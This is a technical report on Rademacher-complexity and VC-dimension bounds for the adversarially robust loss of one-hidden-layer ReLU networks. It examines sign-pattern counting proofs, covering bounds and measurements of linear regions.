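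The fraction is roughly the bound for a linear class with norm limit ΛW, so the hidden layer multiplies that bound by about C*_S·√Π*_S. The number of neurons n does not appear in the formula, and neither does the dimension d when D = 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore call the bound width-independent, though they note that it needs extra assumptions. But both counts are maxima or totals over the whole class, and they can grow with n. They cannot decrease as n increases, because adding a neuron with zero weights to a network leaves its partition of the sample unchanged.

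The theorem has a different form in the appendix, which contains the proof. There, the data norm is multiplied by a constant that depends on p, and is computed by taking the largest absolute value of each coordinate over the sample and then the p*-norm of those d numbers. This norm can be much larger than B. If the sample consists of the d coordinate unit vectors and p = 2, then B = 1 but the appendix's norm is √d, so the bound depends on the dimension again. For p = 2 the constant is 1 and the smaller norm B is enough, because the average length of Σσ_i x_i is at most √(Σ‖x_i‖₂²). The calculations below use p = r = 2, so that D = 1.

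A corollary in the same appendix uses the square root of the summed squared norms, √(Σ‖x_i‖₂²), and has Π*_S in place of √Π*_S. For p = 2 and examples of similar norm, this root grows like √m and cancels the √m in the denominator, so the bound does not shrink as the sample grows.

### The proof, step by step

Fix the random signs σ_i and one network. Its agreement with the signs is

(1/m) Σ_i σ_i y_i Σ_j u_j (w_j·(x_i + εs_i))₊,

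where s_i is the adversary's best step for example i. Now group the examples by sign pattern into C₁, …, C_k, with k ≤ Π*_S. All examples in C_t have the same set P_t of neurons that are on. The sum over neurons is therefore linear within the group, with weight vector

v_t = Σ u_j w_j, summed over P_t.

As before, the limits on the weights give ‖v_t‖₂ ≤ ΛW. The proof also assigns a single step s_t to each group. The agreement then splits into a data term and an ε term:

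(1/m) Σ_t v_t·( Σ_{i in C_t} σ_i y_i x_i ) + (ε/m) Σ_t (v_t·s_t) Σ_{i in C_t} σ_i y_i.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, group C_t contributes to the data term at most ΛW/m times the length of Σσ_i y_i x_i. This length determines the complexity of a linear class on the examples in C_t alone, and its average over the signs σ_i is at most B√|C_t|. In the ε term, v_t·s_t is at most ΛW, and |Σσ_i y_i| is at most √|C_t| on average.

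It remains to add up the groups. Cauchy–Schwarz gives

Σ_t √|C_t| ≤ √(m·k) ≤ √(m·Π*_S),

with equality in the first step when all groups have the same size. For example, 10,000 examples in one group give 100, and the same examples in four equal groups give 4 · 50 = 200. For one fixed partition, the average agreement is therefore at most

ΛW(B + ε)·√Π*_S / √m.

In Rademacher complexity, however, the network can depend on the signs, so the partition can too. Awasthi and colleagues therefore replace the largest value over all partitions with the sum of the values. The sum has C*_S terms, each satisfying the bound just derived, so the final bound gains a factor of C*_S.

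In the printed proof, the data term also gains a factor of 1/2 by an appeal to the symmetry of the signs. Symmetry does not justify this factor, but the factor disappears a few lines later and does not affect the result.

### The resulting generalisation bound

For the ρ-margin loss, the complexity term in the robust margin bound is (2/ρ)·ℜ_S(F̃). With probability at least 1 − δ, every network f in the class then satisfies

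R̃(f) ≤ R̃_S(f) + (2ΛW(B + ε) / (ρ√m)) · C*_S·√Π*_S + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

With m = 50,000, ΛW = 1, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the middle term is about 0.02 times C*_S·√Π*_S. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous unless C*_S·√Π*_S is below about 50. For this term to contribute at most 25 percentage points to the bound on the gap, the product must be below 13. Even if no network split the sample into more than two groups, the class could then produce only eight different partitions.

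### One perturbation per group

The proof assigns the same step s_t to every example in a group. This is correct if no neuron ends at zero and all examples in the group have the same label.

Mixed labels are easy to accommodate. A positive and a negative example can both leave every neuron on, for instance, although the adversary moves them in opposite directions. The proof's definition of s_t omits the label and so overlooks this case. But if no neuron is at zero, the worst-case margin is

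y_i (v_t·x_i) − ε‖v_t‖₂

for either label. The ε term becomes −(ε/m) Σ_t ‖v_t‖₂ Σσ_i, and the same bound applies to it.

Neurons at zero are a harder problem. In the earlier example with orthonormal weight vectors, u = (1, 1) and ε = 1, the inputs 0.1w₁ + 10w₂ and 0.5w₁ + 10w₂ have the same pattern, P = {2} and Z = {1}, but different best steps. Applying the first input's step to the second input gives a network output of 9.405 and a linear sum over P of 9.005. The true worst-case output at the second input is 9.134, but the proof treats all three numbers as equal.

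In general, the worst-case margin of such an example is

y_i (Π_⊥v_t)·x_i − √(ε² − ‖Π_Z x_i‖₂²)·‖Π_⊥v_t‖₂,

with the same projections as in the formula for the best step. The square root varies between examples in the same group. It also changes as the weight vectors of the neurons at zero turn, even if the partition stays the same, so it can partly follow the random signs. The proof contains no bound for this effect.

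Examples with an empty P cause no difficulty because their worst-case margin is zero. The gap affects only examples that leave some neurons on and others at zero. Such examples are common when the label is positive.

Despite the gap, the theorem holds trivially whenever C*_S·√Π*_S is at least √m. No worst-case output exceeds ΛW(B + ε) in absolute value, so the complexity cannot exceed that number either, and in this case the theorem's bound is at least that large. The gap leaves the theorem in doubt only when C*_S·√Π*_S is below √m, which is when the bound would be informative.

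### The cost of summing over partitions

A single ReLU in the plane shows how loose the sum over partitions can make the bound. The example uses m = 10,000 points on the unit circle, in general position, with neighbours at most 11° apart. All labels are +1, the output weight is 1, and ε = 0.1.

After the attack, the neuron is on for x exactly when w·x > 0.1‖w‖₂, meaning x lies within 84.3° of w. All other points have output zero and form one group. Each network therefore splits the sample into at most two groups, and Π*_S = 2.

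As w turns through a full circle, an arc of about 168.5° slides over the points. Each point leaves the arc once and is the rearmost point in it just before leaving, so the m points give m different sets on which the neuron is on. Two different sets define the same partition only if they are complements. No two of these sets are, because two such arcs cover at most 337° of the circle and the remaining 23° must contain sample points. So C*_S is at least 10,000. Since each point also enters the arc once, the exact count is 20,001, including the single-group partition for w = 0.

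The factor that multiplies W(B + ε) in the theorem is therefore at least

10,000 · √2 / √10,000 ≈ 141.

With B + ε = 1.1, the bound is at least 156W, although the neuron's output under attack never exceeds 0.9W. The direct bound for a single ReLU is W/100 + 0.1W/200 = 0.0105W. The rest of the proof does not cause this gap, since all the labels agree and the only neuron is never at zero for a point that matters.

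The discrepancy grows with more data, because quadrupling the number of points doubles the theorem's bound and halves the direct one. The theorem's bound shrinks only if C*_S·√Π*_S grows more slowly than √m, but in this example it grows like m.

### Replacing the sum by a logarithm

The sum is wasteful because the partitions do not each add to the complexity. For given signs, the learner benefits only from the best one. A standard inequality for unions of function classes uses this. If F₁, …, F_K are classes whose functions never exceed A in absolute value on the sample, then

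ℜ_S(F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_K) ≤ max_k ℜ_S(F_k) + A·√(2 log K / m).

To see why, let M_k be the best agreement between the random signs and any function in F_k. The mean of M_k is the complexity of F_k. Reversing one sign changes M_k by at most 2A/m, so M_k rarely differs from its mean by much more than A/√m, and the probability of a larger deviation falls as fast as for a Gaussian variable. On average, the largest of M_1, …, M_K therefore exceeds the largest of their means by at most A·√(2 log K / m).

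This tool predates Theorem 10. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir prove it with a slightly larger constant in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017). The constant above appears in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026), which studies programs that search for a formula to fit the data. Each formula has a tree structure, chosen from a finite list, and continuous numerical constants. The paper's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of structures, because the program chooses among them. *Resolution-Consistent Greedy Neural Approximation on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) states the same inequality for functions bounded by 1.

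Sign patterns fit this scheme well because a partition is discrete and the weights vary continuously within it. The following bound follows from combining the inequality with the proof of Theorem 10, but Awasthi and colleagues do not state it. It covers networks in which no neuron ends at zero on an example that leaves other neurons on.

For each partition, let F_k contain every function that assigns one vector v_t with ‖v_t‖₂ ≤ ΛW to each group and has the value y_i(v_t·x_i) − ε‖v_t‖₂ on the examples in that group. This class includes the worst-case margins of all networks with that partition. An empty P corresponds to v_t = 0. The group-by-group estimate bounds the complexity of F_k by ΛW(B + ε)·√Π*_S/√m, and no value exceeds ΛW(B + ε). The inequality for unions then gives

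ℜ_S(F̃) ≤ ( ΛW(B + ε) / √m ) · ( √Π*_S + √(2 log K) ).

The number K can count every combination of a partition and a sign pattern for each group. The definition of F_k does not specify which neurons are on, so for this version it is enough to count partitions, which gives K = C*_S. A sum now replaces the product C*_S·√Π*_S, and C*_S appears in it only inside a logarithm.

In the plane example, K = 20,001 and the new factor is √2 + √(2 log 20,001) ≈ 5.9. The table compares the three bounds for W = 1 and different sample sizes.

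| Points m | Theorem 10 (at least) | With the logarithm | Direct bound for one ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6 | 0.51 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 156 | 0.065 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,556 | 0.0075 | 0.00105 |

The repaired bound shrinks almost as fast as the direct one and stays within a factor of about seven of it in this range.

### What the patterns add to the partitions

Counting patterns as well as partitions makes K larger, but it also allows a better estimate for each class. If the pattern of every example is fixed, then so is the set A_j of examples for which neuron j is on. Rearranging the data term by neuron instead of by group gives

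(1/m) Σ_j u_j w_j·h_j, where h_j = Σ_{i in A_j} σ_i y_i x_i.

Since the absolute values of the u_j add up to at most Λ, this is at most ΛW/m times the largest of the lengths ‖h_j‖₂. Each length averages at most B√m, and taking the largest of n lengths adds at most B·√(2m log n), by the same argument about deviations. The number of groups no longer matters for the data term. It remains only in the ε term, where the adversary's step depends on the whole pattern. Altogether,

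ℜ_S(F̃) ≤ (ΛW/√m) · [ B(1 + √(2 log n)) + (ε/2)·√Π*_S + (B + ε)·√(2 log K) ],

where K now counts combinations of partition and patterns. The factor 1/2 in the ε term is legitimate, because the best choice of ‖v_t‖₂ is zero whenever the signs in a group add up to a positive number.

For B = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 50, the first two terms in the brackets are 3.8 and 0.05·√Π*_S. Even if every one of 10,000 examples had its own pattern, the second term would be only 5. When the budget is small compared with the data, a large Π*_S therefore raises the bound much less than the earlier bounds suggest, and K becomes the count that matters. However, if the number of patterns stays equal to the number of examples as the sample grows, the term in Π*_S contributes εΛW/2 at every sample size, so the bound does not go to zero.

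### The covering bound

Theorem 7 of Awasthi and colleagues bounds the same complexity without using sign patterns. Its proof approximates the infinite class by a finite set of networks, called a cover. Every network in the class has weights close to those of a network in the cover.

The approximation must hold for worst-case outputs, even though the adversary may choose different perturbed inputs for two similar networks. Let x* be the worst input for network g, meaning the perturbed input that gives g its smallest margin. The worst-case margin of another network f is at most the margin of f at x*, so it exceeds the worst-case margin of g by at most the difference between f and g at x*. Exchanging f and g gives the reverse inequality. The argument does not need a formula for the adversary's step, and it applies to any Lipschitz activation function that is zero at zero.

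The proof covers the output weights to within Λ/(2√m) in the 1-norm and each weight vector to within W/(2√m). Worst-case outputs then differ by at most ΛW(B + ε)/√m from those of the nearest network in the cover. Massart's lemma, the version of the union inequality in which each class has only one function, bounds the complexity of the cover itself. If the cover has N networks, the total is

( ΛW(B + ε) / √m ) · ( 1 + √(2 log N) ).

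A ball of radius R in k dimensions has a cover of radius δ with at most (3R/δ)^k points. Both choices of radius give 3R/δ = 6√m. The n weight vectors have d dimensions each and contribute nd to the exponent. The output weights form an n-dimensional vector and contribute n, so the total is n(d + 1). Awasthi and colleagues count d instead of n for the output weights and get d(n + 1), which makes the bound too small when the network has more neurons than input dimensions. The general formula of Xiao and colleagues adds up the sizes of all the weight matrices, which also gives n(d + 1) for one hidden layer.

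The paper also prints three different logarithms. For d = 10, n = 50 and m = 10,000, they lead to the following factors.

| Source of the formula | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 7 in the main text | 1 + √(d(n+1) log 36) | 43.8 |
| Theorem 7 in the appendix | 1 + √(d(n+1) log(9m)) | 77.3 |
| End of the proof | 1 + √(2d(n+1) log(6√m)) | 81.8 |
| End of the proof, corrected exponent | 1 + √(2n(d+1) log(6√m)) | 84.9 |

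Since 2 log(6√m) = log(36m), the version in the main text appears to be missing a factor of m inside the logarithm. The proof cannot give a constant logarithm, because its cover gets finer as the sample grows. The corrected factor is 84.9. Dividing it by √m = 100 gives a complexity bound of 0.85·ΛW(B + ε), only 15% below the trivial bound.

The network has only 550 weights, but with ΛW = 1, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the complexity term of the margin bound doesn't fall below 1 until about 170,000 examples, or below 0.25 until about 3.2 million.

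Xiao and colleagues remove the factor √(log m) by combining covers of many different radii. They describe their result as strictly tighter for one hidden layer, but this comparison concerns growth rates. Their bound has a leading constant of 24, and for d = 10 and n = 50 its factor is 24·√(550 log 6) ≈ 753. If the norm limits had the same values in both bounds, theirs would be smaller only for samples of more than 10⁴⁴⁵ examples. The norm limits also differ in meaning, since Xiao and colleagues restrict the Frobenius norm of the whole weight matrix and Awasthi and colleagues restrict each neuron separately.

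### What a count must achieve

The covering bound and the repaired pattern bound have the same form. The covering bound has the factor 1 + √(2 log N), where N is the number of networks in the cover, and the pattern bound has √Π*_S + √(2 log K). The pattern bound can be tighter only if K is far enough below N to offset its larger first term.

For d = 10, n = 50 and m = 10,000, the cover has N = 600⁵⁵⁰ networks, or about 10¹⁵²⁸. The table shows how large the pattern counts can be before the pattern bounds become looser than the covering bound, which has a factor of 84.9.

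| Groups Π*_S | Largest C*_S in Theorem 10 | Largest K with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | about 10¹⁵¹³ |
| 100 | 8 | about 10¹²¹⁸ |
| 2,500 | 1 | about 10²⁶⁴ |
| 7,500 | none | none |

Theorem 10 allows very few partitions, and the single ReLU in the plane already had more than 10,000 for a sample of this size. The logarithm allows enormous counts, but the last two rows show that having many groups removes the advantage. The refined version that counts patterns can handle more groups. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it would beat the covering bound even with 10,000 groups, provided that K stayed below about 10¹²⁸⁴.

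With two groups and a sample of size m, K must be below about m³⁷⁸ for this bound to beat the covering bound. The network has 550 weights, and if K were m⁵⁵⁰, the logarithmic term alone would be about 101 and the covering bound would be better. As the sample grows, the permitted exponent falls towards half the number of weights, because the spacing of the cover is proportional to 1/√m. For the bound to beat covering on large samples with a fixed number of groups, the number of partitions must therefore grow no faster than m^(n(d+1)/2). A bound independent of width and dimension requires the much stricter condition that the exponent does not increase with n or d.

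## How many partitions there are, in theory and in trained networks

For large samples and a fixed number of groups, the repaired pattern bound can be tighter than the covering bound only if K, the number of partitions and patterns that appears inside the pattern bound's logarithm, grows no faster than m^(n(d+1)/2). Without an adversary, classical geometry gives the exact growth rate of K, which exceeds this limit whenever the inputs have more than three dimensions.

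### Regions of input space and cells of weight space

*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) records neuron states in a table with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. It treats this table as a function of both the inputs and the weights, which allows two kinds of counting.

If the weights stay fixed and an input moves, its row changes whenever it crosses a hyperplane where some neuron is at zero. These hyperplanes cut the input space into linear regions. Without an adversary, Π_S(W) counts only the regions that contain data.

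If the sample stays fixed and the weights move, the table changes whenever a weight vector w_j crosses a hyperplane w·x_i = 0. These hyperplanes cut the weight space into cells, and all the networks in one cell have the same table. The number K in the generalisation bound is a count of cells, whereas most published measurements concern regions.

### Cover's count for one neuron

Suppose that the m sample points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent (or all of them, if m < d). Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that hyperplanes through the origin can then split the points into "on" and "off" in exactly

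2 · [ C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1) ]

ways. For points in special positions, the number is smaller. Three points in the plane give 2 · (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 conceivable labellings. In the earlier example with three points spanning less than 180°, the missing two are those in which the middle point differs from both its neighbours.

The proof adds one point at a time. Let T(m, d) be the number of cells into which m points cut a d-dimensional weight space. A new point adds a hyperplane, which splits every cell it passes through into two. The old hyperplanes cut the new one into T(m, d−1) pieces, because it is itself a space of dimension d − 1, and each piece splits one cell. Hence

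T(m+1, d) = T(m, d) + T(m, d−1),

and the formula follows by induction. A fourth point in the plane, for example, raises the count from 6 to 6 + 2 = 8.

| Points m | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 10 | All labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 92 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 200 | 9,902 | about 3.8 × 10¹² | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 99,990,002 | about 5.5 × 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

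The column for d = 3 repeats the numbers given earlier for half-planes, because each point in the plane can be given a third coordinate equal to 1. Any half-plane, even one whose edge misses the origin, can then be written as a half-space in three dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin.

### A layer of n neurons

Without an adversary, the neurons' states do not affect one another and their weight vectors vary independently. The number of on/off tables for n neurons is therefore exactly the n-th power of Cover's count. For fixed d, Cover's count grows like m^(d−1), so

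log K ≈ n(d−1) log m,

apart from terms that do not depend on m. This is of order nd log m. Allowing neurons to be exactly at zero changes the count only by a factor that does not depend on m.

Many tables can lead to the same partition of the sample. For three points in the plane and two neurons, there are 6² = 36 tables but only four partitions. Even so, when n and d are fixed, C*_S, which counts partitions alone, grows at the same rate as the number of tables. In a partition with G groups, each neuron is on for some collection of whole groups, so at most 2^(Gn) tables lead to that partition. G cannot exceed the number of linear regions, which does not depend on m. The number of partitions therefore also grows like m^(n(d−1)).

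The exponent n(d−1) exceeds the permitted n(d+1)/2 when d > 3. For such inputs, using the exact number of cells in the repaired bound gives a worse result than covering does once the sample is large enough.

In the example with d = 10, n = 50 and m = 10,000, Cover's count to the 50th power is about 10¹⁵³⁷, close to the roughly 10¹⁵²⁸ networks in the cover from the proof of Theorem 7. With 10,000 groups, the refined pattern bound needed K below about 10¹²⁸⁴ to be the tighter bound. If tables that differ only in how the neurons are numbered are counted as the same table, K is divided by 50!, which leaves about 10¹⁴⁷³ and is still too large.

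The two methods nearly agree because both describe a network by its weights to a limited precision. A cover rounds the weights to a grid, and a cell contains all the weights that give the same signs on the sample. Cells may be much finer than the bound requires, since neighbouring cells can contain networks with almost the same outputs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a similar objection, that counting regions may overestimate how non-linear a network effectively is.

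### Warren's bound and the VC dimension of ordinary networks

Cover's formula applies only to linear functions of the weights. Hugh Warren's bound, from 1968, covers polynomials. In the slightly improved form that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use, M polynomials of degree at most D in N ≤ M variables have at most

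2 · (2eMD/N)^N

sign vectors, where each sign records only whether the polynomial is positive. To distinguish zero from negative as well, one can add the negative of every polynomial to the list, which doubles M.

This bound is looser because it is more general. For three points in the plane it gives 133 instead of 6. A hidden layer has mn functions w_j·x_i in nd variables, so the bound becomes 2 · (2em/d)^(nd). In the example with 50 neurons this is about 10¹⁸⁶⁸, compared with the exact 10¹⁵³⁷. The bound's logarithm is again of order nd log m.

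Bartlett and colleagues use Warren's bound to limit the VC dimension of deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, in the setting without an adversary. They fix m inputs and divide the weight space into cells, one layer at a time. Within each cell of the first division, every first-layer neuron has a fixed state at every input. The inputs to the second layer are then polynomials in the weights, so Warren's bound limits how many smaller cells the second layer's signs create. The degree of the polynomials rises by one with each layer. After the last hidden layer, the network's output at each input is a single polynomial within each cell, so applying the bound once more limits the number of ways the network can label the m inputs.

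With one hidden layer and no biases, there are two steps. The first produces at most 2 · (2em/d)^(nd) cells. In each cell, the m outputs are polynomials of degree 2 in the n(d+1) weights, so they have at most 2 · (4em/(n(d+1)))^(n(d+1)) sign vectors. If the class shatters the m inputs, the product of these two numbers must be at least 2^m. For d = 10 and n = 50, the network has 550 weights and this condition fails once m exceeds about 10,470, so that is an upper bound on its VC dimension.

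For ReLU networks with q weights and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound on the VC dimension of order qL log q. They also construct networks whose VC dimension is of order qL log(q/L), so the upper bound is nearly tight for the class as a whole. The construction stores long strings of binary digits in single weights and reads them out in later layers.

### When the adversary chooses the inputs

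The argument for ordinary networks relies on evaluating every network in a cell at the same m inputs. Under attack, the inputs differ from network to network, because the adversary's step depends on all the weights.

A single neuron causes little trouble. With a positive label and a Euclidean budget, it stays on when w·x > ε‖w‖₂, which is equivalent to

w·x > 0 and (w·x)² > ε²‖w‖₂².

Two polynomials of degree at most 2 therefore determine each example's state. Warren's bound is then 2 · (8em/d)^d, so the attack raises the bound by a factor of 4^d, which does not depend on the sample size.

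For several neurons, a small enough budget leaves at least as many tables as there are without an adversary. If we pick one weight matrix from each cell, with no neuron at zero for any example, then some positive budget is too small to change any of their tables, because there are finitely many cells. How small depends on the sample. A bound on K whose exponent does not depend on n or d therefore cannot hold for all budgets, although it could in principle hold above some minimum budget.

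An upper bound is easiest to prove when the adversary has only k options for each example. One can then apply the cell argument to all mk perturbed inputs and compare each example's outputs in pairs. The logarithm of the resulting bound is of order nd log(mk). *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) likewise bounds the VC dimension of robust losses in terms of the logarithm of the number of options. A ball contains infinitely many options, and approximating it by a fine grid takes a number of points exponential in d.

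Semialgebraic geometry, the study of sets defined by polynomial inequalities, can handle the whole ball. Gourdeau and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, apply it to half-spaces under a Euclidean attack. They count an error if the learned half-space and the true one disagree anywhere in the ball around x. The statement "there is a perturbation at which they disagree" contains a quantifier over d real numbers. A theorem of Renegar replaces it with a combination of at most 10^(Cd²) polynomial inequalities in x and the weights, of degree at most 10^(C′d), where C and C′ are constants. A theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum then bounds the VC dimension by

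2k · log(8e · degree · number of inequalities),

where k is the number of weights. With k = 2d + 2, the result is of order d³. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the more usual definition of robust error, which compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the label of the original one, leads to a bound linear in d.

No published cell count or VC bound appears to exist for the robust loss of ReLU networks when the adversary can choose any perturbation in a norm ball. Xiao and colleagues point out that the papers that defined VC dimensions for robust losses did not explain how to compute them for neural networks.

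The same tools do give a rough count for one hidden layer and a Euclidean budget. Each example has 3ⁿ conceivable triples (P, Z, N), and for each triple the earlier formula gives a candidate step and the resulting margin. Clearing the fractions and square roots leaves polynomials in the weights whose degree is proportional to n. Their signs determine which candidates really produce the triple they assume, and comparing the valid candidates in pairs shows which one the adversary prefers. This takes roughly 9ⁿ polynomials per example. Apart from ties and examples whose worst-case margin is zero, Warren's bound then puts log K at order

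nd · (log m + n).

The extra n makes this estimate of log K much larger. For d = 10, n = 50 and m = 10,000, it is about 65,000, compared with about 3,540 without an adversary. The factor √(2 log K) would then be about 360, and the bound is worse than the trivial one whenever this factor exceeds √m = 100. The true number of cells may be far smaller, since most candidate triples never compete with one another. Proving that would require a better understanding of which patterns the adversary can choose between.

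### Sign patterns in convex training

Sign patterns over a sample also appear in work on training. One can train a network with one hidden layer by solving a convex problem, which requires listing the on/off patterns that a single neuron can have on the training sample and giving each pattern its own weights. Without an adversary, the length of this list is Cover's count.

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) extends the method to adversarial training. Perturbing the data can change the patterns, so the list must also include those that occur on perturbed data, which may make it longer. The method then constrains each pattern to stay the same throughout the perturbation set. The result is an upper bound on the original adversarial training problem if the network is wide enough. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex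 Optimization* (2024) writes the worst-case output as the minimum of a single affine function of the perturbation, which also requires fixed patterns.

In practice, neither method uses the full list. The 2024 paper reports that with a few thousand sampled patterns, the convex problem matches or exceeds the test accuracy of ordinary non-convex training, even for image classification. A good network can thus be found among a tiny fraction of the cells. A uniform bound over the whole class must still count all of them, but a class restricted beforehand to a fixed list of patterns would have a much smaller K.

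### Linear regions in trained networks

Measurements on trained networks mostly concern the regions of input space. The theoretical maximum number of activation patterns grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that at random initialisation the average number is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. In their experiments, the number stayed near this level during training, even when the networks had to memorise their data.

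The result does not limit how many patterns a training sample of images can have. One of their MNIST networks had 784 inputs and 96 neurons, in three hidden layers of 32. Raising the number of neurons to the power of the number of inputs gives 96⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁵⁴, far more than the 2⁹⁶ on/off patterns that 96 neurons can have. The result is informative for inputs of low dimension, or along lines and planes through the input space.

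Later work covers only the neighbourhood of the data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) place points around an example, at distance r along 25 random perpendicular directions and their opposites. They define local complexity as the number of neurons whose input changes sign among these points. In most experiments r is 0.005, and they average over about 1,000 training examples.

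The experiments used a network with four layers of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps, as well as convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The local complexity typically fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries between regions moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary.

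Accuracy on PGD-perturbed test images also rose late in training. In the MNIST network, the final fall in complexity and the rise in robustness began after roughly 10,000 steps. Robustness began to rise at about the same point in the residual network on CIFAR-10, and after 200,000 steps that network's accuracy under attack was almost equal to its ordinary test accuracy. With batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' inputs during training, the gain in robustness came much later or not at all.

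In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) give a theoretical reason for a connection between region boundaries and robustness. They define local complexity as the average density of region boundaries near the data, with a little random noise in the biases. They prove that, up to correction terms, this density is at least a constant times the average length of the network's gradient. The constant becomes small if the later layers can greatly amplify changes. A network with few boundaries near the data therefore tends to have small gradients there, so small perturbations change its output little. They repeated the MNIST experiment with a network of the same size and again found that complexity and gradients fell as robustness rose.

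The evidence for a link with robustness is suggestive but indirect. Patel and Montúfar find more complicated behaviour in other settings and say their inequality may not fully explain the relation. They also observe that small gradients make attacks such as PGD less effective. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from weaker attacks rather than greater robustness. They leave a generalisation bound based on local complexity to future work.

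### Groups of examples in trained networks

A network can have few boundaries near the data and still split the examples into many groups. If every example lies deep inside its own region, the local complexity is close to zero, but there are as many groups as examples. Conversely, a single boundary through a dense cluster of examples gives a high local complexity but only two groups.

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) measures the groups directly, at unperturbed inputs. It defines the redundancy ratio as (n − m)/n when n examples lie in m regions. In this report's notation, where m is instead the sample size, the ratio is 1 − Π_S(W)/m for ε = 0. The paper concludes that trained networks act as hash encoders, which means that examples rarely share a pattern and Π_S(W) is close to the sample size.

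A calculation with random weights gives the same expectation. A neuron with a randomly directed weight vector separates two examples at an angle θ with probability θ/180°. Two examples 10° apart therefore share the states of all 500 neurons in a layer with probability (17/18)⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹³. A sample of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs. If no pair is closer than 10°, the chance that any two examples share a pattern is at most about 1 in 50,000.

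The patterns at worst-case inputs may differ from those at unperturbed inputs. For a ball around a data point, *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) computes a number C such that at most 2^C linear regions meet the ball, and it tracks C during training. If C = 0, the ball lies in a single region, so an adversary confined to it cannot change any neuron's state, and the unperturbed and worst-case patterns are the same. If training pushed the boundaries further than ε from every example, the adversarial count would equal the ordinary one, which may be as large as the number of examples in the sample.

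The neighbourhoods that Humayun and colleagues examine are too small to show whether this happens. Their weakest attack on MNIST changes each pixel by up to 0.03, which can move an image of 784 pixels by a Euclidean distance of 0.84. That is 168 times the usual frame radius of 0.005.

Whether adversarial training lowers the number of patterns is unknown. The networks that Humayun and colleagues studied became robust under ordinary training, and no published experiment appears to count the patterns of a training sample at worst-case inputs. Such an experiment would attack every training example, record the neurons' states at the perturbed input and count the distinct rows, for both an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. The result would be an estimate, as measured robust accuracy is. Even a low count would not by itself tighten Theorem 10, because the theorem's counts also cover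 networks that training never reaches.

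## Counting the labellings of perturbed examples

Awasthi and colleagues count the ways perturbed examples label neurons. Most of the theory of robust learning uses the usual arrangement, in which classifiers label perturbed examples. Some definitions in that theory are also called adversarial or robust shattering, but they measure something else.

Let H be a class of classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, and let D be its VC dimension. The perturbation set U(x) consists of the inputs to which the adversary may move x. For a norm-bounded adversary, it is the ball of radius ε around x. A classifier makes a robust error on (x, y) if it gives any point of U(x) a label other than y. Its robust error rate is the probability that it makes a robust error on a new example.

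### The VC dimension of the robust loss class

Every classifier in H defines a function that is 1 on the labelled examples where it makes a robust error and 0 on the others. These functions form the robust loss class. Its VC dimension, D̃, is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the classifiers in H can produce every pattern of robust errors.

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) introduced this number as the adversarial VC-dimension. The paper replaces each classifier with a corrupted version that outputs a third value, "always wrong", wherever the original assigns both labels within U(x). Learning the original classifiers against an adversary is then equivalent to learning the corrupted ones without an adversary, so the standard theory applies. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of error patterns, and Massart's lemma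 converts this into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

The natural learning rule is robust empirical risk minimisation, which returns the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Adversarial training approximates it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within α of the best robust error rate in H if the number of examples is at least a constant times

(D̃ log(D̃/α) + log(1/δ)) / α².

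A finite count is therefore sufficient here, provided that D̃ itself is finite.

### Half-spaces keep their dimension

Half-spaces in d dimensions, with boundaries that need not pass through the origin, have VC dimension d + 1. Cullina and colleagues prove that D̃ is also d + 1 for every norm and every finite budget.

We can write a half-space as a·x > b, with a scaled to have length 1 in the dual norm. The signed distance of example i from the boundary is then y_i(a·x_i − b), and the half-space is robustly correct on that example exactly when this distance exceeds ε. For n examples, the vector of signed distances depends linearly on the d + 1 numbers in a and b, so all such vectors lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1.

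If n > d + 1, some non-zero vector v is perpendicular to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its coordinates sum to at least zero. No half-space can be robustly correct on exactly the examples with v_i > 0. If one were, the sum of v_i · (distance_i − ε) would be positive, but because v is perpendicular to the subspace, the sum equals −ε Σ v_i, which is at most zero. Conversely, half-spaces produce all the error patterns on d + 1 suitably placed points that are far apart compared with ε.

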